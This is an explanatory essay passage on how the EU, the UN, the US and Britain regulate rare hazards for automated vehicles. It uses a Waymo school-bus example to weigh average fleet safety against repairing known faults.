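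Few rare hazards are this easy to express in a formula. For everything outside its minimum list, the regulation requires the manufacturer to generate further scenarios and document the method. Manufacturers can use expert knowledge to identify hazardous events, as Czarnecki does with guidewords, or search their data, as fleet operators do. The values they choose for critical scenarios should not be limited to those already in a database. A manufacturer whose flood recordings all show shallow water should still test deep water if it is reasonably foreseeable.

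The regulation also includes a test of average risk. It defines unreasonable risk as overall risk higher than that of comparable manual driving, and it suggests a guideline of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. At 25 mph this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate. By the $3/N$ rule, demonstrating this rate would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. No company could drive that far before approval, so in practice most of the evidence has to come from the scenarios and the documentation.

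The EU also capped how many of these vehicles a manufacturer could sell, which limits the harm from hazards that everyone overlooked. According to EUR-Lex, a 2026 amendment lifted the cap first for automated valet parking, where cars move very slowly, and added safety checks in selected scenarios.

### Rules elsewhere

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a United Nations forum had approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. One is a technical regulation that countries such as the United States can choose to write into national law. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of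 them do.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft technical regulation relies on a safety case and on monitoring after release. The regulation sets general requirements for driving, such as that the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and no numerical performance limits. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, with no approach presumed better than another. Two manufacturers with very different hazard lists could therefore both comply if each could defend its list.

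China's rules may be stricter than the UN draft. China's representative said that they build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley found no federal regulation specific to automated driving as of March 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public whether the UN text would suit the United States, which is free not to adopt it. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes regulators pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers throughout the first half of the year. A company can thus put a driverless car on American roads without showing a federal regulator any list of rare scenarios. After something goes wrong, however, American law can address specific scenarios. Waymo issued recalls concerning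 school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes despite its excellent average safety record.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is unusual in setting two safety aims together. The government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. A fleet could meet the second aim by replacing drunk and distracted drivers and still fail the first.

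### A good average and a known fault

Waymo is close to being such a fleet. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's published injury rates drives 200 million miles a year. It would have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, or 620 fewer a year. Suppose also that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus 100 times a year and that one pass in 100 injures a child, which is surely too pessimistic. The fault would then cause one injury a year, while the fleet would avoid 620 injury crashes.

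There is a strong case for judging by the average and keeping the cars on the road. The 620 people who would otherwise have been in injury crashes matter as much as the child, even though nobody can name them. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Even stopping the fleet for just two hours on each of 180 school days would cut its driving by about 4%. If human drivers made those trips instead, preventing one injury crash would lead to about 25 others a year.

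It would also be very difficult to hold a fleet to the human average in every situation separately. Even if its cars matched human drivers in all 347 of Czarnecki's conditions, testing each one with the usual 5% error rate would wrongly flag the fleet as worse in about 17. Usually there would be no human figure for comparison, because nobody records how many miles people drive past smoking manholes, and Waymo can't even adjust its comparison for the time of day.

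The argument for judging each situation starts from the options a company has once it knows about a fault. Besides running the fleet with the fault or taking it off the road, the company can repair the fault, which costs money but still avoids all 620 crashes. If repairs take months, it can avoid bus routes at boarding times, as Koopman proposed, which would reduce driving far less than a two-hour shutdown. A good average doesn't justify refusing either option. If regulators accepted it as a justification, the companies with the best records would have the least reason to repair rare faults.

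The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers choose to ride, and many road users benefit from having fewer drunk drivers, but children at a bus stop may be in more danger than before. A careful driver who learned of the mistake would also stop making it, as Koopman's point about repeat offences implies.

A fault already on the list can also become more dangerous without warning. Cars that mishandle floods may do little harm in a dry year and then fail together in one storm. But regulators could not simply tell companies to start with the scenario their cars handle worst, because that rule, like scenario boosting, ignores how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does.

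The average is the better guide to whether a fleet should be on the road at all, because it counts everyone the cars injure and everyone they spare. It doesn't help much in deciding how long a company may leave a known fault unrepaired. The reasonable-driver test works better for that, at least for situations that careful people handle easily, such as a stopped school bus. The hardest cases are faults that the company can neither repair quickly nor avoid with a narrow restriction. For example, a car that occasionally misreads a police officer's gestures can't stay away from police officers, so the company and the regulator would have to compare the likely injuries from the fault with those from taking the cars off the road.
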